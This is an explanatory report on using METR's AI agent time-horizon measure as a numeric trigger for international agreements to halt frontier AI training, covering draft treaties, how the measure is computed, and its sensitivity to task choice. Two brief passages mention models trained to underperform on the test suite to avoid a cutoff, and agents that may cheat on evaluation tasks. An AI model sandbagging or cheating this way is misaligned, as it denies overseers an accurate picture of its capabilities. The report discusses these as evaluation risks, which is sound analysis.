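# AI Agent Time Horizons as a Numeric Trigger for International Halt Agreements

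## Halt agreements, triggers and the idea of a time horizon

A halt agreement is an agreement between states to stop training artificial intelligence (AI) systems beyond some limit. The halt can begin when the agreement enters into force or when a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. If the trigger contains a number, that number is the cutoff. Proposals for halt agreements come mostly from research institutes and campaign groups. These groups are concerned about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and above all about the prospect of artificial superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at every kind of mental work and that humans might be unable to control.

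Most of these proposals set their limits in compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A time horizon instead measures how capable an AI agent is, using the working time of skilled people as its unit. The non-profit evaluator METR introduced the measure in March 2025. A 50% horizon of 40 hours means, roughly, that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person a full working week. In principle, a treaty could require every party to stop training more powerful models once any agent reaches that horizon.

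### Halting at once or on a condition

The campaign group PauseAI wants a global pause by treaty because it believes no country or company will give up its advantage by stopping for long while others carry on. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also proposes an immediate halt. In a footnote, the draft advises against letting research continue for now while states keep the option to shut it down, on the grounds that the situation already seems out of hand and is unlikely to become much clearer with time.

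A conditional halt appeals to governments that do not yet believe the danger is near, because they give up little until the evidence arrives. But a treaty with a time-horizon trigger would need the same machinery as an immediate halt, and it would have to be ready before anyone knew when the trigger would fire. By then, the parties must already know which activities to forbid, how to check on one another and how to respond to a violation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists all of these among its open questions. MIRI's researchers use the name "Off Switch" for the means of halting that governments would build beforehand.

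### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. No party could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could train new models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Models that predate the agreement could receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

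These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer planning a run in the supervised band would report it in advance to a new Coalition Technical Body and provide the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from the United States and from China would each have to approve in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and it could order a pause if monitoring pointed to "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft therefore contains a kind of capability trigger, but without a numeric threshold.

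To make the FLOP limits enforceable, the parties would gather AI chips into declared facilities open to inspection. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres) would have to be in one. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. The drafters calculate that this many chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an undeclared cluster just under the size limit could reach the supervised band but would struggle to exceed it.

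The draft also restricts research into better training methods, which can make models more capable without using more compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the unchanged limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today.

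Scher and colleagues treat limits on compute as a second choice. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict that before training. Operations are easy to define and count, and inspectors can count them before and during a run, while a test of ability needs a model to test. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, still gives the same limits.

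They argue against waiting because of the same uncertainty. If no method can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, a halt planned for just before then may begin too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as any further training, which requires more invasive measures. A model that could automate much of AI research might also offset limits on hardware by finding more efficient algorithms. While governments wait, chips spread, and states may start to build secret facilities.

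This objection applies to every trigger, but its force depends on the wording of the clause. It is strongest against a rule such as "train no model with a 50% horizon above 40 hours", because a developer would have to know the model's horizon before starting the run. A rule that halts everyone once some existing model passes 40 hours does not need that forecast, but it does need the model that triggers the halt to exceed the cutoff by only a little.

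### A compute threshold followed by audits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds one of its own. The compute limits in the reviewed proposals range from 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (2023), to 10²⁵ FLOP, in PauseAI's proposal. The proposers broadly agree on the aim, so this ten-thousandfold range suggests that little is known about how much compute it takes for AI to become dangerous.

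Their own proposal is a "conditional AI safety treaty". AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose a compute threshold and revise it over time. They or other public bodies would periodically examine each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The United States and China would both have to join for the treaty to be effective.

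Under this treaty, crossing the compute threshold therefore leads to an audit, and only the auditors' verdict can trigger a pause. Scholefield and colleagues leave it to the institutes to decide what counts as unacceptable, and they acknowledge weaknesses in the tests on which the verdict would rest. Changes to a prompt's wording can shift a model's score considerably, and the UK's institute has itself said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

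They also report an argument by Luca Righetti that matters for any capability trigger. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer biology questions may still be no help to a novice who wants to build a weapon. Righetti would first identify the evidence that would convince policymakers and the public to step in, then design tests to produce it. A long time horizon on programming tasks shows that an agent can complete long technical tasks, which is not evidence of that kind. The parties would have to agree beforehand that this ability is reason enough to stop.

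### What a time horizon measures

The evaluator METR defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which it predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent here is a model plus the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps.

METR's typical example of a task that takes hours is debugging a crashing program in which each repair reveals another fault, and the new fault makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours has about an even chance of completing tasks that take four hours for skilled programmers who have never seen the code. METR estimates this horizon by testing the agent on a large set of tasks for which it has human completion times and fitting a curve to the successes and failures.

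METR describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, expressed as the time a person would need to do the task. Many people mistake it for the length of time that an agent can run unattended. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, in part because they often write in one go the code that a person would build up by trial and error. An agent can also run for a long time on short tasks. If it solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR treats this as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. A treaty that defined the horizon as running time would be easy to evade, because a party could shut its agents down after 39 hours and claim to be under a 40-hour cutoff without reducing their ability.

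The "even chance" is an average across tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are skilled but new to the problem, so METR suggests picturing a new hire or freelance contractor rather than someone who has worked on the project for years. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to be very different.

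### The case for a horizon trigger

A search found no published treaty draft with a time-horizon cutoff. The closest provisions are the pause order in the MIRI draft, which has no numeric threshold, and a line in PauseAI's proposal that extends its limits to models expected to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. PauseAI concedes that this rule may be hard to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict. There is still a reasonable case for using a time horizon as a trigger.

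A time horizon is measured in a unit that diplomats already understand. A minister who has no idea what 10²⁴ FLOP can do does know what a week of an engineer's work is. Even Naam, a critic, counts METR's chart among the clearest ways to convey the growth in AI capability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. But people often misinterpreted the original plot, according to *MIT Technology Review* reporting summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Negotiators may therefore all believe they understand a time horizon figure and still mean different things by it.

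The horizon also measures what a system can do rather than the compute used to train it, which is its main advantage over the existing drafts. A FLOP limit goes out of date when a better algorithm lets a developer train the same model with a third of the compute, and some researchers in the review by Scholefield and colleagues want such limits revised every couple of months. A horizon cutoff would not need revising for that reason, because the test result would reflect the better algorithm. It is less clear how well the test result reflects useful ability. Naam argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and that OpenAI's data on its own internal use show task lengths, at 80% success, growing much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

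Finally, the measure has followed a fairly regular trend. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A regular trend would give states some idea of when models will reach a cutoff. However, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year at the start of 2026. At the slower rate, the best 50% horizon would rise from 16 to 40 hours in ten months; at the faster rate, it would do so in under five. A government that relied on the older trend would have about half the time it expected to prepare.

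### What a trigger must satisfy

A usable trigger has to be measurable, early enough, hard to game and acceptable to rivals. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) addresses the related question of when states should relax a limit on AI, and asks that the conditions for doing so be accurate, verifiable, respectful of sovereignty and backed by precedent. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty above verifiability. Verifiability should probably rank higher for a trigger that starts a halt, because training continues while parties dispute whether the trigger has fired, whereas a limit stays in force while they dispute whether to relax it.

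A trigger is measurable if parties who distrust each other can look at the same evidence and reach the same answer. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control has often used numerical caps for this purpose, such as the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. A bomb's yield is a physical quantity, but a time horizon is an estimate that depends on the set of tasks used. When METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, its estimates for models it had already tested changed somewhat. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but the update's full title describes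 the capabilities as also "getting harder to measure".

The trigger must also fire while a halt can still prevent the harm. The cutoff must therefore be below the feared ability by a margin that covers the time needed for testing and for states to act, as well as the size of the jump from one model to the next. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody knows where the feared ability lies. A horizon cutoff does not answer this objection, because it replaces a guess about dangerous compute with a guess about dangerous task length, though task length is at least closer to the feared ability.

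Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy a relaxation condition, whatever its purpose. Under a trigger, they would instead want a low score. A developer could get one by testing a model with poor tools or too little effort, or by training it to underperform on the tasks in the suite. States have the same motive when their own companies are close to the cutoff, and a different one when a rival's companies are.

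It is unclear whether rivals would sign. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American model would probably reach any cutoff first. If the treaty then halted all training everywhere, China would have to stop while behind. If it let each state train up to the cutoff, China could catch up, but the United States would have to agree in advance to wait.

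## How a time horizon is calculated

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) devised the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to compare AI models released over six years. Ordinary tests could not do this because models soon pass any given test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it have no common unit with the old ones. (Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the problem plainly.) Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, instead rated every task by the time a skilled person needs for it, which puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

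The 2025 paper used a suite of 170 tasks, TH1. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of the rest to make TH1.1, which has 228. TH1.1 was already close to saturation by METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues introduced its successor, TH2. TH1 and TH1.1 share the procedure described below but produce different results. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1, so a treaty would have to name the suite along with the cutoff.

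### What counts as a task

A task in these suites consists of written instructions, some starting files (usually code or data) and a program that scores the result. In examples from Kwa and colleagues, picking out the one shell script among four file names takes a person three seconds, and finding a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing code for a graphics chip takes eight hours.

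METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that cannot be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour problems in a row therefore do not count as one long task, and neither does a search for a few facts in a ten-million-word text.

Without such a rule, the measured horizon could be almost any length, depending on the choice of tasks. Suppose an agent solves one-hour problems 99% of the time, and a test designer bundles forty of them into a single "40-hour task". The agent would get all forty right about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67) and would seem able to do a week's work, although no part of it took more than an hour. At 95% per problem, it would complete the bundle only 13% of the time. A treaty would need METR's rule in its definition of a task, and somebody to apply it, because people could disagree about what "trivially" means. For instance, a large program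 can be translated into another language in separate parts, but only after someone has planned how to divide it.

### Timing people

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners, to do it. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and on average they have about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For the longer tasks in TH1, Kwa and colleagues recorded the baseliners' screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than other baseliners. TH1 drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian put the usual number of attempts at about four per task.

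METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three people need one, three and nine hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 27, or three hours. The ordinary average would be four hours and twenty minutes, because the slowest time raises it more. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicted the models' results better than the ordinary average did.

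Counting only successes is a more debatable choice. Kwa and colleagues defend it partly because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom, a lack of the right expertise, or a pay scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early and move on. But often fewer than half the attempts at a long task succeed, and the people who succeed are probably the quicker ones. The task's rated length is then too short, which makes the agent's horizon too short and would make a trigger fire late. When Kwa and colleagues counted the failures, they calculated a horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the baseliners themselves, who could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. They consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. Still, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours is not simply equivalent to a typical professional given 40 hours, who might well fail.

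For some tasks METR has no usable human times, so an expert or researcher estimates the length. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29%. The share is far higher among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, because METR had timed people on only five of them. Timings and estimates both contain sizeable errors, but estimates are cheaper. A cutoff of 40 hours would depend mostly on estimates unless the parties paid for more timing, and having four people work through a single 40-hour task would take 160 hours of labor.

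Baseliners take much longer than insiders would because they lack background on the problem. Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real repairs from one of their own software projects and compared how long they took the project's maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The sample is tiny, and METR designs its test tasks to need less background than these repairs did, so the gap on the suite should be smaller. But at these ratios, 40 hours for a newcomer would be between two and eight hours for an insider. Negotiators who chose a 40-hour cutoff while picturing an experienced employee's week would be setting it much lower than they thought.

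In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the results depend on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. Such a sample is a bigger problem for a fixed cutoff than for comparing models, because every model is measured against the same human times. If METR had hired people who worked a quarter faster, every horizon would be lower, and a model that now measures 40 hours would measure about 30. A treaty would have to specify how to recruit the baseliners, what experience they need and what they may be paid.

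### Running and scoring the agent

METR runs the agent six independent times on every task (eight in the 2025 paper). In each run, the agent works by itself until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can process. How long it takes does not affect the result. An evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, including a human review of runs in which the agent may have cheated.

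Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Tasks with a continuous score need a pass mark, which Kwa and colleagues set at human level. For most tasks, this is the target that the baseliners had to reach. For seven machine-learning research tasks, people instead had a fixed eight hours to do as well as they could, and the pass mark was the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours.

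Partial credit would substantially change the measured horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes on TH1 under pass/fail scoring. With continuous scores, Kwa and colleagues got nearly two hours. They prefer pass/fail scoring because, on most tasks, an agent can more easily average half marks than match a person half the time. If a treaty did not fix the pass marks, two laboratories using the same tasks and runs could therefore disagree about whether a model had passed a 90-minute cutoff.

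### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task. Plotted against each other, these give a scatter of points, and METR draws a logistic curve through them, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task, and t is the task's human time. The symbol exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, and log₂ is the base-2 logarithm, which goes up by one each time the task length doubles. For each agent, the fit estimates h, the 50% horizon, and β, the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

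If a task is as long as the horizon (t = h), the exponent is zero and p is one half. With a slope of 1, the agent has a 27% chance of succeeding on a task twice that long and a 73% chance on a task half as long. With a slope of 2, the chances are 12% and 88%. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate, such as the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

Kwa and colleagues write the formula more compactly as σ((log h − log t) · β), where σ is the logistic function. They do not state the base of the logarithm, but Nguyen and Fithian use base 2. The choice of base changes the scale of β but not the value of h.

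METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The suite contains families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one will often be able to do the others. If every task counted equally, a large family would dominate the result. METR therefore gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A task with no similar tasks in the suite has a weight of 1. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

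METR calculates each agent's horizon from that agent's results alone, so a new Chinese model would not change the measured horizon of an American one. This would remove one source of dispute between treaty parties. Educational testers, by contrast, usually estimate a question's difficulty from every candidate's answers, so one candidate's mark can depend on the others'.

Using the logarithm assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by refitting the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks with a line that could bend. The line was close to straight except between about two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so half-hour tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although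 both are tenfold increases. Overheads may partly explain the flat stretch. In 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, people doing tasks of five to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Any plausible cutoff would be well above this range. But METR notes that TH1.1 has no task over 30 hours, so it gives no evidence on whether the line stays straight between a week and a month.

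### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts six tasks, six times each. The tasks belong to different families, so they have equal weight. The results are invented, but the curves are fits of the formula above to those results.

| Human time | Passes in six runs | Fitted chance | Fitted chance with one pass on the 16-hour task | Fitted chance with six passes on the 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
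| 30 minutes | 6 | 97% | 94% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 34% | 42% | 64% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 11% | 20% | 57% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 3% | 8% | 49% |
| **50% horizon** | | **2.8 hours** | **3.2 hours** | **14.6 hours** |

In the first fit, the curve crosses 50% at 2.8 hours, between the two-hour and four-hour tasks, with a slope of 1.37. If a single run on the longest task changes from a failure to a pass, the horizon rises by 13%, to 3.2 hours. The curve flattens to fit this success, with its slope dropping to 1.04, and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

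In the last column, an extreme case, the agent passes the 16-hour task every time. The other results are unchanged, including five failures in six runs at eight hours. The horizon jumps to 14.6 hours. The formula requires success to fall smoothly with task length, so it cannot represent an agent that usually fails eight-hour tasks but always passes a 16-hour one. The fitted line is nearly flat and matches neither result.

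A real suite has many more tasks, so each one affects the result less, but few of them are long, and a strong agent passes most of those. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the method needs both easy tasks that a model solves and hard tasks that it fails in order to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, which left few failures to pull the curve down at long task lengths.

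Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, though like other models it sometimes failed at tasks that take people a few minutes. In March 2026 METR refitted its curve as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, and the horizon fell to nine hours. A steep curve implies that failure on a trivial task is almost impossible, so a few such failures force the fit towards a shallower curve, which for a strong model reaches 50% at a longer task length.

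METR made a related mistake in its own calculation. Until March 2026 its software included a penalty on steep slopes, which slightly flattened all the curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If a treaty specified the formula but let the tester choose the software, a similar error could shift the measured horizons, so the parties would have to agree on the code and on who may correct it.

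One remedy is to give all agents the same slope. When METR compared ways of fitting the curve, this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it predicted such results better than METR's standard method on all but one of twelve measures. However, each new model tested can change the shared slope and therefore every agent's horizon. The parties could avoid this by fixing the slope when they sign and revising it only at set intervals, though it would become outdated as models changed.

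### What a fitted 50% means

Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in difficulty for an agent. Near its horizon, GPT-5 passed some tasks on every attempt, failed others on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts are only a rough guide, since an agent that passes a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six. Still, the results are far from what we would see if every attempt had a 50% chance of success. The time a task takes humans captures only part of what makes it hard for AI. Different models also tend to succeed on the same tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models.

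If an agent had an even chance on every task at the horizon, it would succeed at least once in three tries on 88% of them. With GPT-5's pattern, the figure is only about 63%, assuming even chances on the mixed tasks, because more tries don't help with the third of tasks it always fails.

An agent can complete some tasks much longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in the 2025 paper and succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. By the time an agent's horizon reached a cutoff of 40 hours, the agent would probably have been completing some 40-hour tasks for a while, a few of them reliably. States that feared one particular ability would need a separate test for it, since a model could have that ability long before its horizon reached the cutoff. They could instead write the clause so that the first success on any 40-hour task triggered the halt. The halt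 would then come much earlier, but a single badly made task could set it off.

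## Which tasks the number depends on

A time horizon depends on both the model and the task suite used to measure it. If METR had built its suite from legal drafting or laboratory biology, the same model would have a different horizon, and nobody could say how different without building that suite and timing people on it. A 40-hour cutoff in a treaty would mean 40 hours on a specific set of tasks, so the parties' choice of tasks would determine much of what the treaty controls.

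### What METR's suite contains and leaves out

By Witkin's count, TH1 included 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, and seven machine-learning research tasks from a set called RE-Bench. The other 97 tasks, which take between a minute and 30 hours, came from HCAST, METR's own collection of software tasks. All 73 tasks that METR added for TH1.1 also came from HCAST, so it supplies most of the tasks in the range where a treaty cutoff would probably lie.

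These software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks are self-contained and scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues list several ways they differ from ordinary work. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, it seldom has to ration a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely makes the whole task fail. Its surroundings change little unless it changes them. Automatic scoring also leaves little room for open-ended answers or value judgments.

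Kwa and colleagues rated every task of a minute or more on 16 such kinds of "messiness". No model averaged more than 30% success on the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result. The 30% is out of date, because it covers models only up to early 2025. It also cannot replace a time horizon, because an average success rate depends on how long the tasks are. But METR agrees that its agents did worse on messier tasks.

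METR also found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organized to accept into a real project.

Even a moderately strict reviewer could shorten a horizon substantially. Suppose a reviewer rejects a quarter of the work that passes the tests, whatever the length of the task. The agent must then pass the tests two times in three to have a 50% chance of satisfying the reviewer. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, that shortens a 50% horizon of 40 hours to about 25. If the reviewer rejected half, the agent would need to pass the tests every time, and it would have practically no 50% horizon. A treaty could use human reviewers to measure useful work more closely, but rival states could then dispute each verdict.

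Witkin also distrusts the human times in HCAST. METR recruited the 140 engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the human times for the 97 tasks in TH1 come from 286 successful attempts, about three per task. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, so people earned more by working slowly. Slow human times make an agent's horizon too long.

METR's bonuses should have limited the incentive to work slowly for more hourly pay. Someone earning $75 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average could earn a $150 bonus for succeeding and another $300 for beating everyone else. An extra hour of dawdling paid $75, so it was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of finishing first by less than 25 percentage points. People who expected to be slow anyway still had a reason to take their time.

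### Other kinds of work

METR has also estimated horizons in other domains and found similar exponential growth at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If they differed by only a factor of 100, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on software could have a horizon of 24 minutes on some other kind of work. If both horizons doubled every four months, the shorter one would take a little over two years to reach 40 hours. A cutoff based on software tasks could therefore halt training while models were poor at most other jobs. It could also miss a model with a longer horizon in a field the task suite doesn't cover.

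The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make a more basic objection in their post *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praise the care METR put into its tasks but call its unit, human completion time, arbitrary. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the passage's length, so there is no single human time for counting words. METR put GPT-4's 50% horizon at about four minutes. Marcus and Davis suspect that someone could put together two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right.

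METR's rule against tasks that split into independent parts deals with the long word count, but it does not show that human time is a good guide to difficulty among the remaining tasks. A commenter on the forum post *How to game the METR plot* refitted METR's data and found that human time accounts for 83% of the variation between tasks in how often models succeed across the whole of TH1, but about half when the tasks that take seconds are excluded.

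A member of the team that built those short tasks replied that a narrower range of task lengths always lowers this figure. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation in success, even if it predicted success well over a wider range. This is correct, but a treaty would use the measure only for long tasks, where the range is narrow and other task features matter more.

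An arbitrary unit is less of a problem for a trigger than for a forecast. States could agree to stop when a model reaches a certain score on a fixed test without believing that the score equals a week of work. But the measure would then lose its main attraction for diplomats, because the hours would only be a label for a test score.

### Changing the suite

METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 shows how much the choice of tasks matters within a single field. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. The new values generally lay within the old margins of error, but estimates fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones.

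| Model | 50% horizon on TH1 (minutes) | 50% horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The change of task suite also altered comparisons between models. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on TH1 and 61 times on TH1.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 on TH1 but only one and a half times on TH1.1. If these two models had belonged to rival states, one state's measured lead would have shrunk without any change to either model.

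From TH1 to TH1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 to 131. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The difference would affect a government's planning, because extending each trend from Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 50% horizon of 40 hours in about eleven months under TH1 and eight and a half under TH1.1.

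METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and only a small share to the new testing software. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR considers a slight change in what the suite measures acceptable for research because the new suite is better.

A treaty would need a rule, which METR did not have, fixing how many tasks come from each domain and each range of lengths, and what makes a task eligible. It would also need a way to convert the cutoff whenever the suite changed. One method is to test an old model on both suites and scale the cutoff in proportion to the change in its horizon. With GPT-5 as the reference model, a cutoff of 40 hours on TH1 would become 62 hours on TH1.1, while with Claude Opus 4.5 it would become 44 hours. The parties would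 therefore have to name the reference models before they knew which ones favored them.

### Tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI has published data on the tasks its researchers give to AI agents. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%.

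Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. All of these tasks come from one AI company. A test suite made mostly of monitoring tasks would give a much longer horizon than one made mostly of inference code.

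In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do. On real tasks inside the companies, agents have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam estimates the horizons that benchmarks imply from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for AI models. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. The horizons that this rule implies are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

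The 16 minutes already includes an adjustment in the agents' favor. Naam raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes assign ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agent's tools sometimes break. He reports that the size of this adjustment does not much affect his conclusions. He also accepts that the newcomers whom METR times may take up to ten times as long as an expert, but points out that 33 and 41 are well above ten.

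The two quantities differ in several ways that affect the ratio, the first being that the larger one is a benchmark-based estimate, not a METR measurement. Multiplying back gives estimates of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the rule is being applied beyond the data used to derive it. Using the four hours that METR did measure, though on another company's model, the gaps are 15-fold and 27-fold.

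OpenAI's and METR's human times may also refer to different people. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, they should be several times shorter than METR's for the same work. Adjusting for this by Naam's full factor of ten leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold. If the estimates describe any competent programmer, no adjustment is needed. OpenAI's description, the "estimated time a human would take", fits either reading.

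Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the internal data do not come from a fixed set, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement since March. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out cases with uncertain outcomes. METR, by contrast, gives every model the same tasks and checks the results with the same programs.

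The 80% rate then magnifies the effect of failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of tasks fail because the request was unclear or a tool broke. To reach 80% overall, the agent must succeed on 94% of the rest. On a curve with a slope of 1, these failures alone make the 80% horizon 2.6 times shorter.

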